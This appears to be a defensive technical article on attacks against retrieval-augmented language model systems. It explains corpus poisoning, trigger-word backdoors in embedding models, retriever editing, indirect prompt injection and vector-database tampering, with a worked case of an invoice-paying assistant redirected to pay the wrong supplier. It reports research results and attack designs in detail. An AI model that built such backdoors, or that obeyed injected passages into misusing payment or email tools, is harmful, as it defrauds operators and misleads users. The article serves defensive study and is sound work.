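# Defending retrieval-augmented language model systems when a retrieval or embedding component is compromised

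## How a retrieval-augmented system works and where it can be tampered with

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up passages relevant to a question, and a language model answers from them. A language model by itself can draw only on what it learned in training, which goes out of date and never included a company's private files, and it also makes things up. Adding the relevant pages of a manual or a contract archive to the model's input gives it a source for its answers, and the operator can update those answers by updating the documents, without retraining the model. The collection of documents that the system searches is its knowledge base.

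*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker can steer the output without touching the model or the user's prompt, by changing the outside content or the components that fetch it. Research has focused mostly on the content. Of the 64 attack papers that the survey sorts by first point of entry, 42 start by poisoning the knowledge base and only 5 by manipulating retrieval. Manipulated retrieval deserves more attention than it has received, because many defences, including some that work well against bad documents, assume the retriever has not been compromised.

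### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company's finance department runs an accounts-payable assistant. An employee types "pay invoice 4471 from Orrin Paper Ltd", and a language model works out the steps. The model has four tools, which are functions that ordinary software executes at the model's request: search the supplier records, read an invoice, send an email, and make a payment. The knowledge base holds a record for each supplier, with its legal name, contacts, bank account and payment terms.

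The assistant reads the invoice, searches for Orrin Paper's record, copies the bank account from the record and calls the payment tool. It deliberately ignores the account number printed on the invoice, because invoices come from outside the company and anyone can print an account number on one. Using the company's own record is therefore a security measure, but it works only if the search returns the right record.

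### One query, step by step

The lookup begins with the documents, long before the employee types anything. In this company, finance staff write the supplier records, and suppliers send in forms and attachments that are stored with them. Other systems take in material from the web or from third-party knowledge bases, which *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the opening for poisoning. An attacker who can write to any of these sources can add a false document or alter a true one. This is usually called corpus poisoning, and it requires the least access of any attack described here.

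An ingestion program, which the operator writes or assembles from open-source libraries, then splits each document into passages short enough to search and to pass to the language model. Whoever controls that program can drop a passage, separate a warning from the figure it refers to, or attach a false source label. The original files don't change, so an auditor who reads them will find nothing wrong.

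Next, an embedding model, which is a neural network, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. Most operators download a model from a public platform or send their text to a provider's service rather than training their own, so their search relies on parameters that someone else produced. An attacker who can change those parameters can change which texts the system treats as similar.

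A vector database, often a cloud service, stores the embeddings along with the passages. An attacker with write access to it can replace an embedding, swap the text attached to it or delete the entry. An attacker who controls the database software can also make it return any passage, regardless of its similarity score.

Now the employee's request arrives, and the assistant sends a search query such as "bank details Orrin Paper Ltd". The embedding model turns the query into an embedding as well, and the system scores every passage d against the query q:

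s(q,d) = cos(f(q), g(d)) = f(q)·g(d) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖g(d)‖)

Here f is the network that embeds queries and g is the network that embeds passages. They are often the same network, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single encoder in its formula. We use two letters because an attacker may change how the system handles queries without changing how it handles passages. The cosine measures the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems instead use the dot product, the numerator of the fraction, which also depends on the embeddings' lengths. In those systems, an attacker with write access to the database can raise the score of a passage that already scores above zero by multiplying its embedding by ten.

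The system passes the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k, to the language model. Some systems first have a second model re-score a longer list. The embedding model and the ranking rule make up the retriever, and anyone who controls either one can control which passages are selected.

Finally, a program combines the top-k passages, the user's request and the operator's standing instructions into one text and passes it to the language model, usually a commercial vendor's. The model writes an answer or calls a tool, and the operator's software carries out the call with the operator's credentials. An attacker who controls the program that combines the text can remove the labels that distinguish passages, request and instructions. An attacker who controls the language model doesn't need to compromise the retriever. According to Tran and colleagues, the document collection determines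 what information is available, the retriever determines which information is selected, and the language model determines how it is used.

### What "embedding poisoning" can mean

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that "poisoning" is too loose a word because it covers attacks on training data, document collections, tool descriptions and stored memories. "Embedding poisoning" is also too loose. Writers use it for at least four things, and a defence against one may not protect against another.

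A toy calculation shows how the three attacks on retrieval differ. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the ones here have two. The query about Orrin Paper Ltd embeds to (0.8, 0.6) and the correct record to (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.96. The knowledge base also holds a record for a different firm, Orrin Paper Services Ltd, at (1, 0), whose similarity to the query is 0.80. The assistant takes only the top passage (k = 1), so it retrieves the correct record. An attacker can spoil this result in three ways.

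| What the attacker changes | Score of the correct record | Score of the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.80 (the other firm's record) |
| Adds a forged record whose text embeds to (0.69, 0.72) | 0.96 | 0.99 (the forgery) |
| Overwrites the other firm's stored embedding with (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 1.00 (the other firm's record) |
| Alters the embedding model so that the query embeds to (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 (the other firm's record) |

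A forged record is text written so that its embedding lands near that of an expected query. The attacker needs no access to the embedding model or the database, only a way to get a document into the collection. Many attacks copy the expected question into the false document, which pulls its embedding toward the query. This copying can give the forgery away, but Jung and colleagues show that an attacker can succeed without it. The forged text is stored in the knowledge base, where anyone who opens it can read it.

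When an attacker alters the stored vector, every document is still authentic. The text of the other firm's record is exactly what finance staff entered, and only the vector stored with it is false. An insider with access to the database could make this change, as could an outsider who had broken into it.

If a change to the embedding model affects only queries, the documents and stored vectors stay the same. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's "supply-chain adversary", who tampers with model files or software packages before the operator installs them, could make such a change. The change can also be designed to take effect only when a query contains a particular word or topic, called the trigger, which makes it a retriever backdoor.

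The fourth usage, in *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), refers to interference with the language model's own internal representation of its input, which can weaken the model's safety training. This usage is unrelated to retrieval.

The three retrieval attacks leave less evidence the more access they require. The forgery requires the least access and leaves the clearest evidence. The altered model requires the most, and someone who inspects both the documents and the vectors in the knowledge base may find nothing.

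### Passages that carry instructions

A retrieved passage can carry malicious instructions as well as false information. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a system will retrieve, so that the language model follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the user was the attacker, but Greshake and colleagues considered an innocent user whose model reads a malicious web page. They made the attack work on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications that they built on GPT-4. In one variant, the Bing sidebar read invisible text on the web page a user had open, and the text changed the model's behaviour.

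The attack works because the language model receives its instructions and the retrieved data as one text. Greshake and colleagues compare processing retrieved data to executing arbitrary code, and show that injected text can control whether and how the model calls other programs. For example, an instruction in the notes field of a supplier record could make the accounts-payable assistant email the payment history to an outside address, because the model has permission to use the email tool.

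Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that forbidding a model to follow any instruction in its input fails because the model needs tool documentation, which is also text from elsewhere that changes what it does. They argue that the difference between a harmful injection and a legitimate change of course depends on provenance, a record of where the text came from, and on how far the change reaches. But a system often learns a passage's origin from the same database that supplied the passage. An attacker who has altered that database may also have falsified the label, such as "entered by finance staff".

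### Privilege, and the deputy who misuses it

Two older ideas from computer security explain why the assistant can do so much damage. Because nobody knows how to build systems without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing them. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Its main purpose, they write, is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs an investigator has to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Their example is the military need-to-know rule.

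Least privilege is based on the assumption that components will fail, which makes it attractive when the retriever is the one that fails. But it can't remove permissions a system needs for its job. The accounts-payable assistant must be able to pay suppliers, so even without any unnecessary permissions, it can still send money to the wrong account.

Norm Hardy described that remaining problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and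 the billing information was lost.

Hardy argues that the code that wrote the output was correct until the operators added the permission. He blames the fact that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He therefore called it a "confused deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can steer into misusing authority the outsider lacks. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, which the user did not have.

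The problem has already turned up in retrieval systems. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration on Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365, in which the assistant exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also uses Hardy's term. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC's David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known fix removes the risk entirely. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the worst outcome of an injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the accounts-payable assistant, that means sending email and making payments as the company.

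Hardy's compiler took the file name from a user, whom the system could at least identify. The assistant's case is worse because it takes the bank account from a retrieved passage, which is not an identifiable user and has no authority to designate anything.

### Why a tampered retriever differs from a bad document

A single bad document must score high enough to enter the top-k, and if k is 5, it may arrive beside four untampered passages that contradict it. It also usually serves a narrow purpose. In their experiments, Jung and colleagues planted ten documents for each question they wanted the system to get wrong. But Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which one optimised passage ranks highly across many unrelated queries. Because such a passage is still a document, the operator can find and delete it.

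A tampered retriever takes part in every query, chooses all k passages and can exclude the legitimate ones. If the knowledge base holds a notice that a supplier's account is under investigation, the retriever can leave it out, and nothing in the language model's input will show that the notice exists. It can also return correct results for nearly every supplier and wrong ones for a single name, so that a spot check of fifty queries finds no errors. Deleting documents from the knowledge base doesn't help, because the fault is in the retriever.

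A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must behave correctly for a protection to hold. If a filter compares the retrieved passages with one another and discards the odd one out, its trusted computing base includes the retriever, because the retriever selected every passage being compared.

An altered embedding model can only choose among passages already in the knowledge base. It can't write new text, and it has no credentials for the email or payment tools. It can act only through the language model, which may detect that something is wrong. An attacker can do more by planting a passage that contains injected instructions and altering the retriever to return it.

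The attack in the accounts-payable case uses an altered embedding model and a genuine supplier record, with no injected instructions or forged documents. Some months earlier, the attacker registered Orrin Paper Services Ltd, did a small job for the company and passed the normal checks for new suppliers. Finance staff entered its record, and everything in that record is true. The attacker then gets an altered embedding model into the company's system. The model works normally until a query mentions Orrin Paper Ltd. When the employee asks for invoice 4471 to be paid, the search returns the record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd. The assistant copies the account number from that record and calls the payment tool.

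The language model might notice the extra word in the name, or it might treat the two names as the same firm. Christodorescu and colleagues warn against relying on such odds for security, because if a check based on a language model refuses a harmful request 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can search for the remaining 1 per cent. The passage contains no suspicious instruction for a scanner to find, its provenance is in order, and its text matches the original document exactly. Even a rule that the assistant may pay only approved suppliers allows the payment, because Orrin Paper Services Ltd is an approved supplier.

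## Tampering with the embedding model

The attack on the accounts-payable assistant depends on an embedding model that works normally for every supplier except Orrin Paper Ltd. An embedding model computes each embedding from the text and a large set of stored numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters, and anyone who can edit the model file can change them afterwards.

### How altered parameters change a ranking

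Suppose an untampered model embeds a query at (1, 0), the correct passage at (0.9, 0.436) and a wrong passage at (0.6, 0.8). All three embeddings have length 1, so the cosine similarity between the query and a passage is their dot product. The correct passage scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.436 = 0.90 and the wrong one scores 0.60, so the search returns the correct passage.

An attacker now alters the model so that a trigger word in the query moves the query's embedding to (0.6, 0.8). With an unaltered model, the extra word would barely change the embedding. The embeddings of both passages stay the same, but their scores change.

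| Query | Score of the correct passage | Score of the wrong passage | Lead of the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger, at (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| With the trigger, at (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.00 | −0.11 |

The correct passage's score drops by only 0.01, so an operator who checks whether good passages still score highly would see nothing unusual. The ranking depends on the differences between scores. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Backdoor in the Loop* that adding the same amount to every score would leave the retrieved set unchanged.

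To rank the wrong passage above the correct one, the attacker only needs to turn the query past the midpoint between them. Measured as angles from the original query, the correct passage lies at 26 degrees and the wrong one at 53, so the midpoint is a little under 40 degrees. Removing a passage from the results is harder than adding one. If the system retrieves five passages, a wrong passage only has to outrank the one in fifth place, but the correct passage drops out only when five others outrank it.

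### Why ordinary tests miss the change

Xu, Hua and Xiao write the attacker's training objective as a sum:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ · L_attack(θ)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model does a task badly. The clean loss is low when queries without the trigger retrieve the passages they should, and the attack loss is low when queries with the trigger retrieve what the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how strongly training favours the attack over ordinary retrieval.

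Operators normally test a new embedding model by running ordinary queries and counting how often it returns the right passages. The clean loss measures almost the same thing, so an attacker who keeps it low trains the model to pass this test. The test could expose the attack only if its queries happened to include the trigger the attacker chose.

### A backdoor that needs no planted document

Xu, Hua and Xiao tested this in September 2026 on two widely used retrievers, E5 and Contriever. They connected each one to a search agent, a language model that searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. The agent searched an ordinary collection of Wikipedia passages. The attacker in their scenario supplies the retriever's model file but can't change the agent or the document collection. The main tests used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which often require facts from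 several documents, and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

They scored the answers with F1, which compares the words of an answer with the words of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

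If the reference is "Orrin Paper Ltd" and the system answers "Orrin Paper Services Ltd", three of the answer's four words match, so precision is 0.75. All three reference words appear, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. F1 is a reasonable measure of quality over a thousand trivia questions, but an answer that would send money to the wrong company can still score high. Researchers usually report F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

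In the simplest version of the attack, the trigger makes the retriever return barely relevant passages instead of useful evidence. Xu, Hua and Xiao trained separate models for three triggers: the word "author", the word "how" and the symbol "##". On questions without the trigger, F1 rose by at most 1.92 points and fell by at most 1.52 compared with the untampered retriever. Adding the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. These losses were larger on HotpotQA, as expected when an answer depends on several documents and the retriever can omit any of them.

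A second version promotes one document that is already in the collection. The researchers picked the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, which is irrelevant to most of the questions. With the trigger present, 99.8 to 100 per cent of questions returned the article among the top three results in every round of searching, and F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. On questions without the trigger, F1 fell by up to 2.37 points, slightly more than in the first version.

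An agent in this system can't avoid the trigger by rewording its search, because the software attaches the user's original question, which contains the trigger, to every new query. If a system sent only the agent's own wording, the query would include the trigger only if the agent repeated it. That wouldn't help the accounts-payable assistant, because its trigger is the supplier's name, which any sensible query for the supplier's bank details would contain.

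The third version favours passages that keep the agent searching. At the strongest of three settings, it made searches 78 to 88 per cent longer, an increase that operators could monitor for. It also raised the use of tokens, the units of text that model providers commonly bill for, by 81 to 87 per cent. Despite the extra searching, F1 fell by 24 to 29 points.

The attack also works when the trigger word appears in a question by chance. Xu, Hua and Xiao also tested 90 unmodified questions that contained "author", such as questions asking who wrote a book. F1 fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points compared with the untampered retrievers. Such questions are too rare to affect an average much. About 0.8 per cent of TriviaQA's questions contain "author" as a separate word. If F1 fell by 15.8 points on each, the larger of the two losses on TriviaQA, the average over the whole set would fall by about 0.13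 points, far less than the ordinary variation between models.

These results are strong evidence that a tampered embedding model can put a chosen document in front of a language model, but weaker evidence about whether the language model will accept it. An article about an Italian cathedral is an implausible source for most questions, and Xu, Hua and Xiao note that an agent may reject an irrelevant passage or answer from its training. The accounts-payable assistant has no training data on Orrin Paper's bank account, and the record it receives looks like the kind of document it searched for. However, the agent in the experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. A stronger model might detect that the record belongs to a different company.

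Even the version that only hides evidence could cost the company money. Suppose the designers had told the assistant to use the account number on the invoice whenever it found no supplier record. An attacker could then hide Orrin Paper's record and send a forged invoice.

### Editing a model for chosen questions

A backdoor can work without a trigger word. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe CAREAttack, which changes a finished model's response to a list of chosen prompts. They call this retriever editing because it adjusts a small part of an existing model instead of retraining all of it. The edit affected 1.58 per cent of the approximately 596 million parameters in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a popular open model. The main editing step for 100 prompts took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor,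 so the attack doesn't require a large laboratory.

The June 2026 experiments covered 100 target prompts in each of three datasets. For every prompt, the researchers added to the knowledge base five passages that supported a false answer. They then compared how many of the five appeared in the top five results with the original embedding model and with the edited one. They also passed the results to two language models and counted how often they gave the false answer. The figures below are for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, with Mistral-7B writing the answers.

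| Dataset | Planted passages in the top five, original model | Planted passages in the top five, edited model | False answers, original model | False answers, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 | 73% | 98% |
| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 | 47% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 | 94% | 96% |

The columns for the original model show the effect of corpus poisoning alone. On HotpotQA, planted passages already filled nearly all the retrieval slots, so editing the retriever added almost nothing. On MS MARCO, the original retriever returned fewer than two of the five planted passages, and editing it roughly doubled the rate of false answers. Tampering with the retriever is most useful to an attacker whose planted text would otherwise rank below genuine passages.

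The edit also pushed correct passages out of the results for the target prompts. On MS MARCO, the average number in the top five fell from 0.30 to 0.04, and Mistral-7B answered only 1 per cent of the target prompts correctly. Results for other prompts hardly changed, and on Natural Questions the average number of correct passages they retrieved shifted by 0.0024. But both language models in this test were small and dated from 2023, and newer models are less likely to give a wrong answer because of a false passage.

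### Using the retriever to deliver instructions

In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran five existing document-poisoning attacks against three language models and found an average success rate of 82.3 per cent. The average fell to 22.3 per cent when they added common instructions to the system's prompt, such as telling the model to check the passages for false information. The models often detected that a planted claim contradicted what they had learned in training.

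An attacker might respond by planting a passage that tells the model to trust the supplied text and ignore its own knowledge. Such an instruction is unrelated to the user's question, so its embedding lies far from the query's and the search won't return it. One text-based method got the instruction retrieved every time, but only by adding words that made the passage read like gibberish. The passage's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 2,818, compared with 35 for normal writing.

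An attacker who controls the embedding model can write the malicious instruction in plain English. Dai and colleagues edited retrievers to return such an instruction for chosen questions, alongside planted passages that supported a false answer. In the main tests, the instruction appeared in the top five results for 96 to 100 per cent of those questions. On Natural Questions with the Contriever retriever, GPT-4o mini gave only the false answer in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent under the best attack that used documents alone.

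The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 90 per cent, but the main results range from 65 to about 95 per cent across six language models, three datasets and two versions of Contriever. The attack still succeeded far more often than every attack it was compared with. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, however, and current ones may comply less often.

In the experiments, targeting one question lowered standard measures of retrieval quality by no more than about 1 point. Targeting 25 questions in the same model lowered some measures by as much as 5 points, and the attack's success rate dropped to around 80 per cent. An attacker who wants to redirect payments for one supplier faces the easier, single-question case.

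In the original plan against the accounts-payable assistant, the language model might detect the extra word in "Orrin Paper Services Ltd". This attack would address that weakness. A planted note could state that Orrin Paper Ltd has changed its name and that the assistant should treat the two records as one. In a sound system, the note would be ranked against every other document about Orrin Paper. A tampered embedding model could cause the system to return it directly below the false record.

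### Backdoors in code search

Programming assistants also use retrieval, giving a language model existing code as an example to follow. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a code retriever to favour code containing a particular variable name when the programmer's request includes an ordinary word ("given", "file" or "get"). The attacker has published insecure code that uses that variable name.

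With only ten insecure snippets in the collection, less than 0.05 per cent of the total, at least one reached the top five for 37 to 51 per cent of the targeted requests. In the detailed results, the highest figure, 51.29 per cent, comes from a test in which the attacker had not seen the code collection, but the paper's introduction attributes it to an attacker who had.

GPT-4o then wrote vulnerable code in 29 to 41 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues found a rate of 18 per cent with no attack, so the backdoor added between 12 and 24 percentage points. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether code was vulnerable, and report that its judgements agreed closely with those of people. For requests without the chosen word, the tampered retriever ranked the right code slightly higher than the clean one did.

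Each of the three trigger words appears in 6 to 8 per cent of requests, so the trigger is not rare. The backdoor still escapes a general quality test because Li and colleagues measured quality on the remaining requests, and because an insecure example can look relevant. For example, a tester who checks only whether the retrieved code handles files will accept code that handles them unsafely.

### What each attack requires

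These attacks build on work from the preceding two years. Long, Deng and colleagues devised a backdoor triggered by grammatical errors, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025). A user can set it off by writing carelessly. The attack in Clop and Teglia's *Backdoored Retrievers* (2024), as Xu, Hua and Xiao describe it, links every query on a chosen topic to one document containing injected instructions. In *TrojanRAG* (2024), Cheng, Ding and colleagues linked chosen words or meanings to malicious passages. They reported that the backdoor worked with various retrievers and language models, and that normal queries still gave good results.

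All of these attackers control the embedding model. They differ in whether they must also get something into the knowledge base.

| Attack | What activates it | What the attacker must add to the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Grammatical errors in the query | Misleading passages |
| *Backdoored Retrievers* | A chosen topic | A document with injected instructions |
| *TrojanRAG* | Chosen words or meanings | Malicious passages |
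| Li and colleagues | A common word in the request | Ten insecure code snippets |
| Dai and colleagues | Chosen questions | An instruction and false passages |
| Liu and colleagues | Chosen prompts | Five false passages per prompt in the experiments, though an existing passage could also serve |
| Xu, Hua and Xiao | A word or symbol | Nothing |

The last column matters for defence because an operator has two chances to stop an attack that needs a planted document, first when accepting the model and again when accepting the document. Strict control over who can add documents would block most of the attacks in the table, even if the tampered model is already running.

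It would not block the attack that Xu, Hua and Xiao describe, which needs only a published model that an operator chooses to install. But the attacker cannot introduce new claims this way. To promote a particular document, the attacker must also know that it is in the collection and roughly what it contains, which is easy to find out for Wikipedia but usually hard for a company's private files.

The accounts-payable attack avoids this difficulty. The attacker supplied the details on the record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd, so they know the record exists and can guess its wording closely.

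### How a tampered model could reach an operator

In the usual scenario, an attacker uploads a tampered model to Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. Dai and colleagues cite figures showing that text encoders, the class that includes embedding models, account for over 45 per cent of downloads there. Many operators look for a version that someone has adapted to their language or field, or compressed to run on cheaper hardware, instead of using the original release. One popular embedding model, bge-m3, has more than 355 adapted versions and 67 compressed ones, and a Korean adaptation has had over 85,000 downloads. These figures show how readily operators install models from people they don't know, but they are not evidence that any of these models is malicious.

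An attacker can also upload a new version later and change which questions the backdoor targets. If the operator lets updates install automatically, careful testing of the first version won't detect the change.

Liu and colleagues add that an attacker could break into an operator's process for updating its models or replace a model just before it goes into use. They also consider a shopping platform that alters its own retriever to promote certain products.

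An attacker who will accept any victim can publish a backdoored model and wait for people to use it. For example, a backdoor triggered by the word "file" can harm every programmer whose assistant uses the model. But a backdoor triggered by the name of a supplier, such as "Orrin Paper Ltd", is useful only in a company that pays that supplier, so the attacker has to get the model into that company. This probably requires learning which embedding model the company uses and gaining access to its update process, or getting help from an employee or contractor. The narrow target makes the attack harder to carry out, but outsiders are also unlikely to discover it, because other users of the model would have no reason to type the supplier's name.

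The papers discussed here report experiments, and Xu, Hua and Xiao state that theirs involved no real users or production systems. They also call this route of attack "already exploitable in practice", based on how operators obtain their models. The experiments show that someone with modest resources can build such a backdoor and that ordinary quality tests are likely to miss it. They provide no estimate of how many tampered embedding models are in circulation.

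## Tampering with the knowledge base and the vector database

An attacker who can't get a tampered embedding model into a company may still be able to get a document into its knowledge base. This is easy with the accounts-payable assistant, because finance staff store the forms and attachments that suppliers send. An attacker with access to the vector database can change the stored entries directly, without adding a document.

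### Getting a false passage retrieved and believed

A planted passage has to succeed twice. The retriever must rank it in the top-k for the target question, and the language model must then give the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a single passage, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer | retrieved)

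If the passage reaches the top-k results for 80 per cent of the ways an employee might phrase a request, and the model bases its answer on it in half of those cases, the attack works 40 per cent of the time.

The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question would rank very highly but contain no answer, while a well-written false statement may rank below genuine passages. Zou and colleagues therefore write a statement that leads a language model to the false answer when the model reads nothing else, then add text that brings the whole passage close to the question. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can tune the added text against it, and one without a copy can use the question itself.

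In their best-known test, Zou and colleagues took target questions from the Natural Questions dataset and planted five passages for each in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the language model.

When k is 5, five planted passages can fill every slot, leaving the model nothing to compare them with. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that planting so many takes considerable effort and is easy to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage per question, which has to outweigh as many as four genuine ones. The passage repeats the question, attributes the correct answer to outdated sources, and states that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. This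 exploits language models' tendency to favour recent information. The passage also avoids commands such as "ignore all other context", which defences against prompt injection can detect.

This fixed wording works poorly when the user asks something slightly different. In an example from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a passage makes the system answer "the 19th century" when a user asks what century we live in, but the system still answers "no" to "Are we living in the 19th century?" In a second version of CorruptRAG, the attacker has a language model rewrite the passage as connected prose so that it also affects answers to related questions. The attacker then checks that a model reading the passage gives the false answer, and tries again if it doesn't.

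A CorruptRAG passage aimed at the accounts-payable assistant would look like a real supplier's letter announcing that Orrin Paper Ltd has closed its old bank account and opened a new one.

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both copy the question into the passage, so a filter can search for the copy. Jung and colleagues found that such a filter kept both attacks' success rates below 12 per cent. Their attack, CamoDocs, published in August 2026, leaves the question out. A language model writes truthful and false drafts on the topic, and a program cuts them into pieces. Because some filters look for tight clusters of similar passages, the program then replaces some words in the truthful pieces to push their embeddings apart, rejecting replacements that make the text read too oddly. Finally, it joins each truthful piece to a false one.

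CamoDocs succeeded on an average of 61.80 per cent of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.09 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 across the defences tested. Both are small commercial models, and larger ones may resist the attack better. CamoDocs also uses more documents than CorruptRAG, with ten per question that often made up at least half of the retrieved passages.

### How the attacks fare in larger collections

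Most early experiments used collections in which few passages answered each question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also tested collections with more of these passages. Their benchmark covers 13 attacks, 7 defences and 5 question-answering datasets. Each dataset also has a medium and a large expansion, which add passages that support the correct answer. The system retrieved five passages and used GPT-4o mini to answer 100 target questions per type of attack.

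The table gives the share of questions that received the attacker's answer when the system had no defence. The PoisonedRAG figures are for an attacker without access to the embedding model.

| Attack | Natural Questions: original | Medium | Large | MS MARCO: original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 89% | 14% | 0% | 76% | 7% | 2% |
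| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% | 96% | 66% | 44% |

PoisonedRAG scored 62 per cent on the original Natural Questions set, far below the 97 per cent that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the change of language model, since Zou and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available. Two other attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, which make a system refuse questions containing a trigger, also scored well below their original results.

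The expansions weakened every attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues say in their introduction that the fixed-wording version of CorruptRAG remained effective, but in their results only the rewritten version did. Several of them also helped invent CorruptRAG, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The benchmark doesn't directly test the claim that CorruptRAG needs only one planted passage. On the original Natural Questions set, the benchmark reports a retrieval F1 of 0.95 for the rewritten version of the attack. If only one of the five retrieved passages were planted, precision would be at most 0.2, and F1 couldn't exceed 0.33 even with perfect recall. So the researchers seem to have planted several passages per question for this attack too.

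If five passages were planted, multiplying F1 by five gives the average number that reached the top five. On the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG placed about 2.4 passages in the top five and succeeded on 11 per cent of questions, while rewritten CorruptRAG placed about 2.0 and succeeded on 50 per cent. On the large expansion, rewritten CorruptRAG placed fewer than one on average and still succeeded on 20 per cent. A persuasive passage can therefore succeed even when outnumbered, though it usually fails when correct passages are plentiful.

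Zhang, Xin and colleagues also varied the rest of the system. All ten language models they tested were vulnerable, although a Claude model was much more resistant than the others. Ranking by dot product was riskier than by cosine similarity, especially when the attacker knew the embedding model. Attacks were less effective in conversations, where the system rewrites each question before searching, so the planted text matches it less closely. They remained about as effective against agents that look up earlier solutions to similar tasks.

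Plentiful correct passages can protect a system, but the accounts-payable assistant benefits little from this because the company keeps only one record of Orrin Paper's bank account, whereas an encyclopaedia may state the same fact on twenty pages. The results for the original datasets are therefore a better guide to the assistant's risk than those for the expansions.

### Editing the database directly

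An intruder who can write to the vector database doesn't have to satisfy both conditions with the same text. The intruder can add an entry that pairs a plain false statement with the embedding of the expected query, which gives the entry a perfect similarity score whatever its text says.

Changing existing entries can be just as effective. Besides its vector and passage, an entry usually holds metadata, such as the passage's source, its date and who may read it.

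| What the intruder does to an entry | Effect on the assistant | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | The search returns the next-nearest record | Check that every source document has an entry |
| Replaces its vector | The record appears for the wrong queries | Recompute the vector from the text |
| Replaces its text | The search finds the entry as usual but supplies false text | Compare the text with the source document |
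| Changes its metadata | A supplier's form appears to come from finance staff, or an old record appears current | Compare the metadata with the system that issued it |

Deleting a record can make a search return the wrong one, because a nearest-neighbour search returns the closest remaining record unless the operator has set a minimum score. In the toy calculation, the record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd came second, so if an intruder deletes the correct record, the search returns the other firm's, as it did with the tampered embedding model. However, the deletion affects every search for Orrin Paper, so an employee might notice that the record has gone.

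The source documents look clean because the search doesn't use them. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes how the index returns only the identifiers of the closest vectors, and the database then uses those identifiers to fetch its own stored records. An auditor who opens Orrin Paper's original file will find the right account number, even if the database has just given the assistant a different one.

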